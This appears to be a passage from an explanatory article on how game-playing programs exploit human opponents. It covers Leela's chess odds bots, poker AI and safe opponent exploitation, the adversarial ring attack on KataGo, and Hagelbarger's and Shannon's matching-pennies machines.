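**Positions that are hard to play.** In the queen-for-knight games, Leela often aimed for a closed position, with the pawns locked together, in which the opponent could make progress only by giving back material. At rook odds it more often kept the position chaotic. Leela's 18 wins in Jerusalem came from complex tactics that masters can usually find with enough time, and few involved obvious blunders. At larger handicaps the opponent has to make larger mistakes to lose, and Kaufman says that a person with an extra queen usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder.

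Some of Leela's choices make sense only if the opponent may overlook something. Chess programmers discussed an old position in which Black can either give up a rook or make a king move that allows a hidden forced checkmate. Ordinary engines give up the rook because that postpones the mate. In the thread on the Liang match, Brunetti (2024) defended the engines' choice because Black is losing even if White misses the mate. Kaufman answered that giving up the rook is like resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the mate, and a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance. Blass thought the knight-odds bot would play the king move.

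A game is drawn by **stalemate** if the player to move has no legal move and is not in check, however much material the other side has. In Navara's sixth game, Leela had only a king and pawns against Navara's king, knight and pawns. Navara blocked the white king so thoroughly that it had no moves left. Leela then gave away its last mobile pawns, and Navara's final capture produced stalemate. A forum member who had played about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot and won roughly 20% of them was surprised by how easily he fell for stalemate tricks in winning endgames.

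Even a player with a winning position can run short of time before finishing the game. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge, so even one extra second a move helped them considerably. Navara's fourth game shows the combined effect of time pressure and a difficult position. His advantage had not objectively shrunk, but he was short of time when Leela broke through in the centre, and his position soon collapsed. He lost the seventh game on time, although Leela was clearly better by then.

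Some players consider these fast games a poor test. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argued that blitz produces too many simple oversights to prove anything and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slower games. This explains why the organisers chose blitz, but Whittington is right that a win at 3+1 can't show how Leela would do against the same person at 60+30. The Benjamin and Jerusalem games are better evidence of that.

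Lichess also calculated the players' accuracy in the Jerusalem games, based on how much each move reduced their chance of winning, as judged by Stockfish. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%. Some players lost with 90–92%, and some drew with as much as 94%. The Leela Chess Zero project concluded that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfect play.

That probably overstates the difficulty. A player who stays a rook ahead can make many second-rate moves that hardly change the chance of winning, so an easy win gets a high figure almost automatically. The figures for the losing players are more informative, because they show that someone can start with an extra rook, play well for most of the game and still lose.

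### How people hit back

The most successful opponents try to make the game simple. Navara gave himself five rules:

1. Keep the king safe.
2. Exchange queens when possible.
3. Keep the position simple and quiet.
4. Avoid lasting weaknesses.
5. Watch the clock.

They worked well until he ran short of time. In his last game, Navara exchanged the right pieces, blocked Leela's pawn advances and played faster than the engine. The winners in Jerusalem also simplified into endgames they could win, as Smerdon had done against Komodo.

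Repetition is an easier way to avoid losing. The odds bots are calibrated for opponents strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so if the opening goes badly for Leela, it often accepts a draw by repetition. Weaker players tend to take the draw, while stronger ones play on for a win. This is one reason Leela's performance rating is higher against stronger players. It also means that a draw against Leela may be a poor measure of how well someone would do by playing on.

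Pablo Restrepo, whose thousands of queen-odds games were described earlier, took this approach to an extreme. In July 2025, he posted three draws at rook odds. In each game he locked the pawns and then mostly moved one piece back and forth, a knight in the first game and his king in the other two. The first game ended after 31 moves. In the others Leela kept rearranging its pieces without breaking through, and the longest lasted 125 moves. Nakamura had just lost a match to the same bot, but he was playing to win. Restrepo chose which games to post, so they don't give a reliable score for this method, but they show that it can work repeatedly.

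Other people look for openings that Leela handles badly. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes one such search. The knight-odds bot follows normal opening theory more often than the queen-odds and rook-odds bots do, which is risky in sharp lines that open the position quickly. The author, who plays as ArnieChipmunk, waited for games in which Leela started with its king's pawn. He then played an eighteenth-century gambit with a bad reputation, in a line with a rook sacrifice that Paul Morphy had devised. He needed several attempts to get the position he wanted, and even a rook endgame with three extra pawns took dozens of moves to win.

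Such a line can work again because the bot doesn't learn between games. Practice also helps more generally. Xiong said his many bullet games against the queen-odds bot were useful preparation for the challenge.

Choosing a slower game may be the most effective countermeasure. In December 2024, Blass listed 16 players who had recently beaten the rook-odds bot and gave the time controls for 14 of them. Only three of those 14 had won at 3+2. Marco Giorgio, who works on the bots, estimated that international masters, who rank just below grandmasters, would score about 50% at 15+10 but only about 10% in blitz.

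### Biases in the online record

The bots' million games on Lichess are a poor sample for estimating Leela's strength because most are casual games, which don't affect anybody's rating. People may play them while tired or talking to an audience, or just to try out an idea, and this makes Leela look stronger than it would against opponents with something at stake.

Online scores also depend on who chooses to play. Before the Navara match, Sadler looked at a month of games by the knight-odds bot. Without its b1 knight, Leela had scored about 92% in 1,123 games against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2389. It then scored 30% against Navara. The online score was a poor predictor of the match because Navara was far stronger than the average online opponent and had prepared for weeks' worth of the bot's tricks.

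Repeat opponents distort the totals further. Blass found that the international master Mario Villanueva had played his last 177 games against the knight-odds bot, most of them at 3+2, with 169 losses and only two wins. Kaufman calculated from this record that Leela's blitz performance was about 3050, far above Magnus Carlsen's rating. But 177 games against one person mainly measure how Leela does against that person. Villanueva may be unusually vulnerable to its style, or he may enjoy playing quickly and not mind losing.

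People also choose when to stop playing, which can affect the scores. Nakamura planned to play three games at knight odds, but after winning one and losing two he kept going in the hope of a second win. He would have scored 33% if he had stopped as planned, but he finished with 12.5%. When players of different strengths stop after a win, those who take longest to win contribute the most games, which shifts the combined score in Leela's favour. Stopping after a win would not by itself bias the combined score of a large group of equally strong players.

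Other biases make people look stronger, as when a player secretly uses an engine or has spent months finding one opening that works. Prize challenges also favour people, because they attract specialists and reward the first successful run. Xiong's 20–14 score against Leela is good, but if the two were equally strong and no games were drawn, he would still do at least that well about one time in five.

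Lichess and FIDE ratings also can't be compared directly. Lichess bullet ratings are generally much higher than Lichess blitz ratings, which are higher than FIDE ratings, so a bot that performs at 3350 in Lichess bullet isn't 500 points stronger than a world champion rated 2850 by FIDE. The networks, search settings and hardware also changed between the matches. The matches with named players clearly show that odds engines have improved since Komodo, but not exactly how large each improvement was.

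## How far a program can leave equilibrium safely

A chess engine that starts without its queen has almost nothing to lose by gambling on its opponent's mistakes. A poker program starts its matches level, and against a single opponent, equilibrium play guarantees that it won't lose on average. It puts that guarantee at risk by targeting a weakness. Good poker also requires mixed strategies, because an opponent who can predict a player's choices can profit from them.

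Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, no more cards will come, and the program can bet 100. The opponent has a middling hand that beats a bluff and loses to a strong hand. In equilibrium, the program bets all its strong hands and bluffs with one weak hand for every two strong ones, and the opponent calls half the time. The table gives the program's total winnings from two strong hands and one weak one.

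| Program's plan | Opponent calls 50% of bets | Opponent calls 70% | Opponent never calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluff with the weak hand (equilibrium) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Never bluff | 300 | 340 | 200 |

The equilibrium plan earns 300 chips however often the opponent calls, so it earns nothing extra from someone who calls too much. Dropping the bluff earns 40 more chips against that person. But if they notice and start folding, the program earns 100 chips less than it could have.

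### What near-equilibrium play wins, and what it leaves

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was the first to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) reports a match of 120,000 hands against four specialists. Libratus won an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands and finished ahead of each professional.

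Before the match, Libratus solved a simplified version of the game, which gave it a rough plan for every situation. During each hand, it worked out the rest of the game in more detail. This is harder than searching ahead in chess. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that the best play in one part of a game with hidden information can depend on the strategy in parts that play never reaches. In the example above, the right number of bluffs depends on how many strong hands the program would have bet.

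Libratus did use its opponents' play, but only to repair itself. According to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017), the program fixed potential weaknesses in its own strategy during the competition, based on what the professionals did. It had no model of how often a particular professional bluffed. Its successor Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, also did without models of individual opponents. It learned a base strategy from eight days of self-play and refined it during each hand. (With six players, an equilibrium strategy carries no guarantee, so the evidence for Pluribus is its results.)

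Two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, is simple enough that researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved it in 2015. Even a perfect counter-strategy would win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from their program. Newall (2018), in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, notes that nobody could beat it in a lifetime of play.

Such programs can still miss most of the available profit. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, played a near-equilibrium program against seven other limit hold'em programs and built a counter-strategy for each opponent, typically from 5 million observed hands. Winnings are given in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller fixed bet. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

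| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Tailored counter-strategy | Share won by near-equilibrium play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 4% |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 4% |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 26% |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 37% |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 52% |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 58% |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 66% |

The near-equilibrium program beat every opponent, but against the two weakest it won the smallest share of what a best response could have won. The true shares may be even lower, because the counter-strategies used to estimate them were only approximate best responses. Libratus has no comparable figure because nobody knows the best response to a human professional.

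### The best trade between profit and risk

The earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent, who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, is simple enough to work out the trade exactly. Let the program play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Against this opponent it earns an average of

$$\frac{p-s}{4}$$

An opponent who knows the mix can hold the program to $s-r$ by always playing paper, or to $r-p$ by always playing scissors. Suppose the program is willing to lose at most $e$ a round in the worst case. Then $r-s$ and $p-r$ can each be at most $e$, so $p-s$ can be at most $2e$, and the program can earn at most $e/2$. It reaches this limit with the mix

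$$r=\tfrac13,\qquad p=\tfrac13+e,\qquad s=\tfrac13-e$$

This works until $e=1/3$, when the program has stopped playing scissors. To play paper more often, it then has to play rock less often, and the profit becomes $(1+e)/8$, which grows only a quarter as fast.

A simpler method is to blend the two extreme strategies by playing paper with probability $e$ and otherwise choosing a move uniformly at random. The blend has an exploitability of $e$ and earns $e/4$.

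| Exploitability $e$ | Best mix (rock, paper, scissors) | Profit of the best mix | Profit of the blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.33, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.60 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 1.00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The blend does worse because it plays less rock as well as less scissors, and rock beats an opponent who switches to scissors. The best mix plays no less rock, and it earns two thirds of the maximum profit at one third of the maximum risk.

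### Restricted Nash response

Poker has too many strategies to list each one with its worst case. Johanson and colleagues reached the same trade-off by solving a slightly different game, in which the opponent follows the opponent model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible against the program. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a random draw before the game that only the opponent sees. The program's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at $p=0$ and a best response to the model at $p=1$.

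Write $g$ for a strategy's profit against the model, measured from the value of the game, and $e$ for its exploitability. A restricted Nash response maximises

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,e$$

In the rock-paper-scissors example, each unit of risk up to $e=1/3$ adds half a unit of profit, which is worthwhile if $p/2>1-p$, or $p>2/3$. Beyond $e=1/3$, each unit of risk adds only an eighth of a unit, which is worthwhile if $p>8/9$.

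| Probability $p$ that the opponent follows the model | Restricted Nash response |
| --- | --- |
| Below 2/3 | Uniform play |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, scissors 0 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper |

So a program that is 60% sure of its model should ignore the model here. The best strategy also changes abruptly at $p=2/3$, the only value at which a cautious mix such as the one for $e=0.1$ is optimal, and even there it ties with the others. When Johanson and colleagues varied $p$ in poker, however, they found many intermediate strategies. Giving up a little profit against the model often made the program much less exploitable.

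Their main theorem is that in two-player zero-sum games, for every $p$ above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response does. Any strategy that did would also have a higher total in the formula, which the restricted Nash response already maximizes. But the theorem covers only profit against the model. If the model is wrong, the program may earn nothing extra, and the only guarantee is that it can't lose more than $e$ a hand relative to the value of the game.

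The same formula limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy has a total of at least 0, so the restricted Nash response must too, which gives

$$e\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,g$$

At $p=0.5$, the exploitability can't exceed the profit against the model. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested a version that looks only a few moves ahead so that it can be used in larger games. In Leduc, the six-card poker game, this version's exploitability at $p=0.5$ rarely reached a tenth of the profit.

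Johanson and colleagues then repeated their limit hold'em tests with restricted Nash responses, choosing $p$ so that each had an exploitability near 100 millibets. The results for strategies aimed at A60 show the method's trade-off. The last column is a plain average over the other six opponents in the earlier table.

| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Average against the other six |
| --- | --- | --- |
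| Approximate best response to A60 | 2,170 | −447 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 15 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 59 |

The restricted Nash response won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did. It did worse than that program against the other opponents, though not disastrously, so it is the better choice only if A60 or a similar opponent turns up often enough.

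A program can prepare several counter-strategies and switch to whichever is winning. The researchers tested this with four counter-strategies in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs they had not used in preparation, the team of restricted Nash responses won more than near-equilibrium play, while a similar team of best responses did badly. This is encouraging for play against unfamiliar opponents, although two programs are a small sample.

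### When the program has seen too little

Five million hands is far more than anyone will play against one person. Even in the Libratus match, each professional played only about 30,000 hands. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) studied how restricted Nash response performs when observations are scarce. They modelled their opponent on Orange, an overly aggressive program whose flaws could be exploited for at most 28 millibets a game.

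With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising $p$ made the counter-strategy both more exploitable and less profitable. The researchers had filled gaps in the model by assuming that Orange would call, and the counter-strategy exploited these assumed calls. Even a million games of Orange against itself were useless for building the model, because Orange never entered many of the situations that a counter-strategy might create. To get good data, the researchers had Orange play a program that never folds and otherwise calls or raises at random. A person's ordinary games probably leave similar gaps.

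Their solution, data-biased response, replaces the single $p$ with a separate confidence $c(I)$ for each decision point $I$, meaning a situation as the player sees it. There the simulated opponent plays

$$c(I)\times\text{model}+(1-c(I))\times\text{free play},\qquad c(I)=P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{n_I+s}$$

where $n_I$ is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act at that point, $P_{\max}$ is an upper limit on confidence, and $s$ controls how quickly confidence grows. With $P_{\max}=1$ and $s=1$, confidence is 0 before any observation, 50% after one and 91% after ten. At a decision point it has never seen, the program assumes the strongest possible reply, so it doesn't need to invent a habit.

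Johanson and Bowling also gave this formula a statistical justification. With $P_{\max}=1$, the strategy is the best protection against a worst-case choice of prior beliefs about the opponent, as long as those beliefs carry no more weight than $s$ observations at each decision point. (The beliefs take the form of independent Dirichlet distributions, a standard way to represent uncertainty about frequencies.)

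A variant whose confidence rises linearly over ten observations produced useful strategies from as few as 100 and as many as a million observed games, and also from games Orange played against itself. The gain from 100 or even 1,000 games was very small, but trying to exploit Orange no longer did much damage.

In these experiments, the program had the advantage of seeing both players' cards after every game. In real poker, a player who folds keeps the cards hidden, which makes it hard to tell a cautious player from one who has had bad cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much a program can learn about such hidden behaviour without giving up its guaranteed result. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) judges that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with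 hidden information.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can lose a little on every hand, and those losses add up over a long match. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) gave methods that exploit an opponent without lowering the guaranteed total. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, report that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured this was impossible.

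Their idea was to keep an account of the opponent's gifts. A gift is a mistake that benefits a player who is using an equilibrium strategy. The method known as "risk what you've won in expectation" works like this, where $v$ is the value of one round:

1. The account $k_1$ starts at 0.
2. In round $t$, the program considers only strategies with an exploitability of at most $k_t$. It plays the one that does best against its opponent model.
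3. After the opponent's action $a_t$, the program updates the account to $k_{t+1}=k_t+u(x_t,a_t)-v$, where $u(x_t,a_t)$ is the average result of its mixed strategy $x_t$ against that action.

The account uses the average result instead of the actual one, so a lucky win doesn't count as a gift. The theorem is that over $T$ rounds, the program's expected total is at least $Tv$, whatever the opponent does. This holds because a strategy with an exploitability of at most $k_t$ averages at least $v-k_t$ against any action, so the account never drops below 0. The account at the end equals the sum of the average results minus $Tv$, so that sum is at least $Tv$.

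The theorem requires a two-player zero-sum game. The program must know the value of the game and be able to find strategies with exactly the level of safety it needs, including an equilibrium strategy for the first round. In games with hidden cards, the version Jeary and Turrini describe assumes that the opponent's cards become visible after each hand. It counts only the gifts that must have occurred, assuming the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation that didn't arise. The guarantee covers expected winnings, so a program can still lose chips through bad luck.

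The method doesn't help against our rock-paper-scissors opponent. Uniform play gains nothing from the opponent's mistakes, so the account stays at 0 and the program always plays uniformly.

Suppose we add a rule that a player who answers late loses 0.2 points to the other and the round ends. The opponent is late once, so the account rises to 0.2, and in the next round the program can play the best mix for $e=0.2$, which is rock 1/3, paper 8/15 and scissors 2/15. If the opponent plays rock, as the biased opponent does half the time, the average result is 0.4 and the account rises to 0.6. If the opponent plays paper or scissors, the average result is −0.2, the account is empty again, and the program must return to uniform play. An opponent who was late on purpose to lure the program out of equilibrium can, on average, win back only the 0.2 points lost by being late.

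Jeary and Turrini adapted the method for programs that don't have an exact equilibrium strategy, which includes every program for full no-limit hold'em. They replaced $v$ with the worst-case result of the program's normal strategy, so that exploiting an opponent can't worsen that guarantee. They tested this in variants of Kuhn poker, which normally has three cards. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and one opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response. Two of the three adapted methods improved the program's results significantly against every type of opponent.

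### A fixed budget for losses

Waiting for gifts can be slow, so a program may prefer to risk a small loss from the start. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, let the user set a limit on exploitability, such as 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc. The program counts how often its opponent bets, calls and folds in broad groups of situations, and adds a habit to its model only when the difference from equilibrium is statistically clear. It computes restricted responses for increasing values of $p$, calculates the exact exploitability of each, and plays only those within the limit.

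They tested the method in 800-hand matches against 24 artificial opponents. Gains are in chips per hand, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Strategy | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Half equilibrium, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

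The blend was about 14 times as exploitable for roughly the same gain, a much bigger difference than in rock-paper-scissors. In a game like Leduc, a best response to a near-equilibrium model makes extreme choices for tiny advantages, and the blend takes on part of the resulting risk.

The limit also held against an opponent who first showed an obvious weakness and then played a best response to whatever the program did. Li and Huang's program lost 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it. The limit is still a weaker guarantee than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because losing 0.15 chips a hand would add up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

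Staying safe was easier than learning how to exploit opponents. Half of the opponents had one or two glaring faults, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium almost everywhere, which Li and Huang think is common in human play. The program found something to exploit in only one of these 12 subtler opponents after 800 hands, in five after 2,400 and in seven after 5,000. If people's mistakes are mostly of this kind, a careful program will play its equilibrium strategy through a typical evening of poker.

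A neural network trained against many kinds of opponent might recognise a type of player sooner. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) takes this approach, and in Leduc its largest gains came against the most exploitable opponents, such as reckless bettors. It also nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy. That result shows basic competence but is weak evidence of safety, because in rock-paper-scissors even always playing paper, which is easy to exploit, breaks even against uniform play.

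### Opponents who make cheap mistakes more often

A restricted Nash response treats the opponent's habits as fixed, but most people avoid a mistake more often when it costs more. The quantal, or softmax, rule is a standard way to represent this. It gives option $a$, which is worth $u(a)$ to the opponent, a probability proportional to

$$e^{\lambda u(a)}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant. At $\lambda=0$ the opponent chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the opponent approaches perfect play.

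If there are two options whose values differ by $d$, the opponent picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\lambda d})$ and loses an average of

$$\frac{d}{1+e^{\lambda d}}$$

For $\lambda=1$, this gives:

| Cost of the mistake | Chance of the mistake | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 4.00 | 1.8% | 0.07 |

The opponent's average loss is highest when the mistake loses about 1.28 points. A program that wants to exploit such an opponent should therefore offer choices in which the mistake is moderately serious. It shouldn't give up more than 0.28 points of its guaranteed result to offer such a choice, because no single choice between two options gains it more than that on average.

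In rock-paper-scissors, a program can't profit by departing from uniform play if its opponent has learned how often it plays each option and responds by the softmax rule. The values of the opponent's three options always add up to 0, so an opponent who favors the better ones even slightly can't lose on average. For example, if the program always plays paper and $\lambda=2$, the opponent chooses scissors 87% of the time and the program loses an average of 0.85 points a round.

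This also makes the computation harder, because the opponent's probabilities change whenever the program's strategy does, so the program can't insert a fixed model and solve the modified game as before. A softmax rule based on the true values of moves would also underestimate how often people make very serious mistakes. In the chess odds games, people often make them because they misjudge what a move is worth.

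### Tests against people

The experiments with restricted Nash response, data-biased response, gifts and loss limits all used programs as opponents. The best evidence from play against people, the Libratus match, supports staying near equilibrium, at least against professionals.

An earlier contest came closer to testing exploitative play. In July 2007, the University of Alberta's program Polaris played four 500-hand matches of limit hold'em against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami and lost overall. One of its strategies, Orange, was an equilibrium strategy for a game in which the winner of a hand gets 7% more than usual, which made it too aggressive for ordinary poker. Using Orange was therefore a general gamble on aggression and was not tailored to Laak or Eslami.

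A match of 500 games can't show which strategy is better. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of a single game at about 6,000 millibets, so the average over 500 games has a standard error of about 270 millibets. A strong player hopes to win about 50 per game. Having two people play the same cards from opposite sides, as the organisers did in 2007, removes only some of the luck.

Exploitability may not be the best guide to safety against people. Davis (2015) notes that it often correlates poorly with match results, because it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. A weakness that takes millions of hands to find is a small danger against someone who will play a few hundred. How quickly people notice that a program has changed its play matters more, and tests against other programs can't measure that.

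### Strong programs that are not at equilibrium

Outside small games, programs usually don't start from an equilibrium strategy. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) explains that measuring a strategy's worst case normally means going through the whole game tree, so developers of large programs often don't know how exploitable their programs are. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore proposes a looser standard, similar to Jeary and Turrini's, which allows for weaknesses that a program already has.

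Such weaknesses can be large in Go. The exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in their version of AlphaZero depended on a quirk of computer scoring, but researchers later found a real weakness in KataGo. They trained an attacker in the same way, and it won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any person. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the whole ring. In early 2023, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

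KataGo learned to beat every professional by playing millions of games against itself, but it did not learn to count the liberties of a ring of stones, which a competent club player can do. Its developers added positions with such rings to its training, yet later attackers still found ways to beat it.

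## Programs that learn the patterns in people's choices

In chess, Go and poker, much of a program's success comes from playing the game well, so it's hard to tell how much the program has learned about people. In matching pennies, a program has almost nothing to learn except the patterns in its opponent's choices. Two players secretly choose heads or tails and then show their choices. One player wins if they match, and the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium strategy is to choose at random with equal chances, which, as in rock-paper-scissors, gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. To win more than half the plays, a program has to predict the other player.

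### Two relay machines at Bell Labs

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs used relays, or electrically operated switches, to build a machine that played matching pennies against his colleagues. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) presented it as a step towards computers that could adjust to the changing needs of telephone customers.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes SEER's rules. SEER distinguished eight situations by three facts: whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. Each situation had a counter that went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when changing would have won. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so old plays soon stopped mattering. SEER also stored its last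 two results in each situation. If it had won both, it always followed the counter; if it had won one, it did so with three-to-one odds; and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

The last rule protected SEER from players who had worked out how it predicted their choices. If its predictions kept failing in a situation, it went back to equilibrium play there.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* that SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53.3%. The edge is small, but over so many plays it is about 6.5 standard deviations above an even score, so it can't be due to luck.

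Claude Shannon then built a simpler version with about half as many relays. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the memo in which he described it, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". Shannon's machine recorded the player's behavior instead of its own:

1. It identifies the situation from the player's last two results and whether the player repeated or changed their choice between them. This again gives eight situations.
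2. It looks up what the player did on the last two occasions in the same situation.
3. If the player repeated their choice both times, it predicts another repeat. If the player changed both times, it predicts another change.
4. If the two responses differ, or there aren't two yet, it chooses at random.
5. After the play, it replaces the older of the two responses with the new one.

Suppose a player loses with heads, changes to tails and loses again. The last two times this situation came up, the player changed, so the machine predicts a change back to heads and chooses heads to match it. If the player stays with tails instead, the machine loses the play and its record for this situation becomes one change and one repeat. The next time the situation comes up, the machine will choose at random.

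The whole memory consists of eight situations with two responses each. To see how much such a short record can win, suppose that in some situation a player repeats with probability $p$, independently each time. The machine predicts a repeat with probability $p^2$, predicts a change with probability $(1-p)^2$ and otherwise guesses, so it wins with probability

$$p^3+(1-p)^3+p(1-p)=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

| Chance that the player repeats | Shannon's machine wins | Always predicting a repeat wins |
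| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

The machine fails to exploit most of a weak habit because two responses are too small a sample. With a longer record, it would do better against a player with fixed habits but take longer to adjust when the player changed them.

A player who knows the rule and keeps track of all eight records can win 75% of the plays, though few people could do this in their heads. Whenever the machine makes a firm prediction, the player does the opposite and wins. The two stored responses then differ, so the machine guesses at random the next time that situation occurs, and the player can use that play to set up another firm prediction.

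Shannon's and Hagelbarger's colleagues eventually connected the two machines through a third that acted as umpire. Over several thousand plays, Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the match in software, with ten games of 200 plays. Shannon's machine led in only seven games after 50 plays, when many of its records were still nearly empty. After 100 plays it led in all ten, by an average of 55.8 to 44.2.

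The researchers also wrote a program that stores the entire game and searches it for the longest earlier sequence that matches the most recent plays. It beat both older designs, winning about 57% of 200 plays against Shannon's. They say all three programs usually beat people too, but they consider their tests against people too few to report.

### People are poor at being random

If a player chose independently at random each time, these programs would have no pattern to find. In *Mind Reader*, a report on a later program inspired by the two machines, Satat explains that people find it extremely hard to choose this way. They tend to let earlier choices and results influence the next choice.

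The influence is weak, though. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) tested two psychological models of how people misjudge randomness. The models had a mean squared prediction error of about 0.249, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If the true chance of one of two outcomes is $0.5+d$, a perfect forecast has an average error of

$$(0.5+d)(0.5-d)=0.25-d^2$$

An improvement of 0.001 therefore corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.03, or being right roughly 53% of the time, which is close to SEER's score against people. The tasks were different, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but both figures suggest that a simple predictor gets a small advantage on each play and needs many plays to benefit from it.

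In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), Wang, Xu and Zhou had 360 students play 300 rounds each for money, in groups of six with new random pairs every round. They left one group out of their analysis because it hardly ever changed its choices. The other players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which is close to equilibrium. Always playing paper against them would have earned only about 0.04 points a round.

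But the choice in one round depended on the result of the previous one. After a win, players were considerably more likely to repeat their choice than to switch to either alternative. After a loss, they most often switched to the option that would have beaten the opponent's last choice, except in the groups where a win paid barely more than a tie. Someone who lost with rock against paper, for instance, tended to play scissors next. A program should therefore play its opponent's last choice after a win, and whatever beats that choice after a loss.

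Counting how often a person plays rock can't reveal this habit, because it applies to all three options and leaves their totals nearly equal. The habit showed up in the groups as a whole, which drifted slowly from rock towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. Wang and colleagues predicted the average speed of this drift fairly accurately using only the measured chances that players would repeat or switch after a win, tie or loss.

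The students faced a new opponent each round, so they had little chance to learn and punish any one person's habits. People might drop a habit if a program kept exploiting it. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (2019) also cautions that the win-stay, lose-shift account is only "phenomenological", meaning that it describes the choices without explaining how learning produces or changes them.

### How much later programs win

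*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) shows that a program could win nearly every round against someone who always followed win-stay, lose-shift, even if the program never saw the scores. Real players only tend to follow this rule, so programs will win far fewer rounds against them.

A program can also exploit a person's uneven choices without a theory of how people behave. In a comment on the blog post *What writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me* (2025), a reader recommends "no-regret" algorithms. These guarantee that, in the long run, the program does almost as well as if it had made the best single choice every time. Against a random player it breaks even, and against someone who plays rock 36% of the time it eventually does about as well as always playing paper.

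A no-regret algorithm can take a long time to match the best fixed choice. For multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm of this kind, the guarantee allows a shortfall of about 47 points over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, which is more than the 40 or so points that always playing paper would earn against that person. The basic algorithm also tracks only the results of fixed choices, so it isn't guaranteed to exploit win-stay, lose-shift. For that, it would need to track the results of rules such as "after winning, play what the loser played".

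Tian and colleagues used a more psychological model for matching pennies, and their program beat 27 of 30 volunteers. If the volunteers had been equally matched with it, its chance of beating at least 27 of them would have been about 4 in a million. The program could have done this while predicting far fewer than 90% of their choices, because a program that wins 55% of individual plays would win about 99% of 500-play matches.

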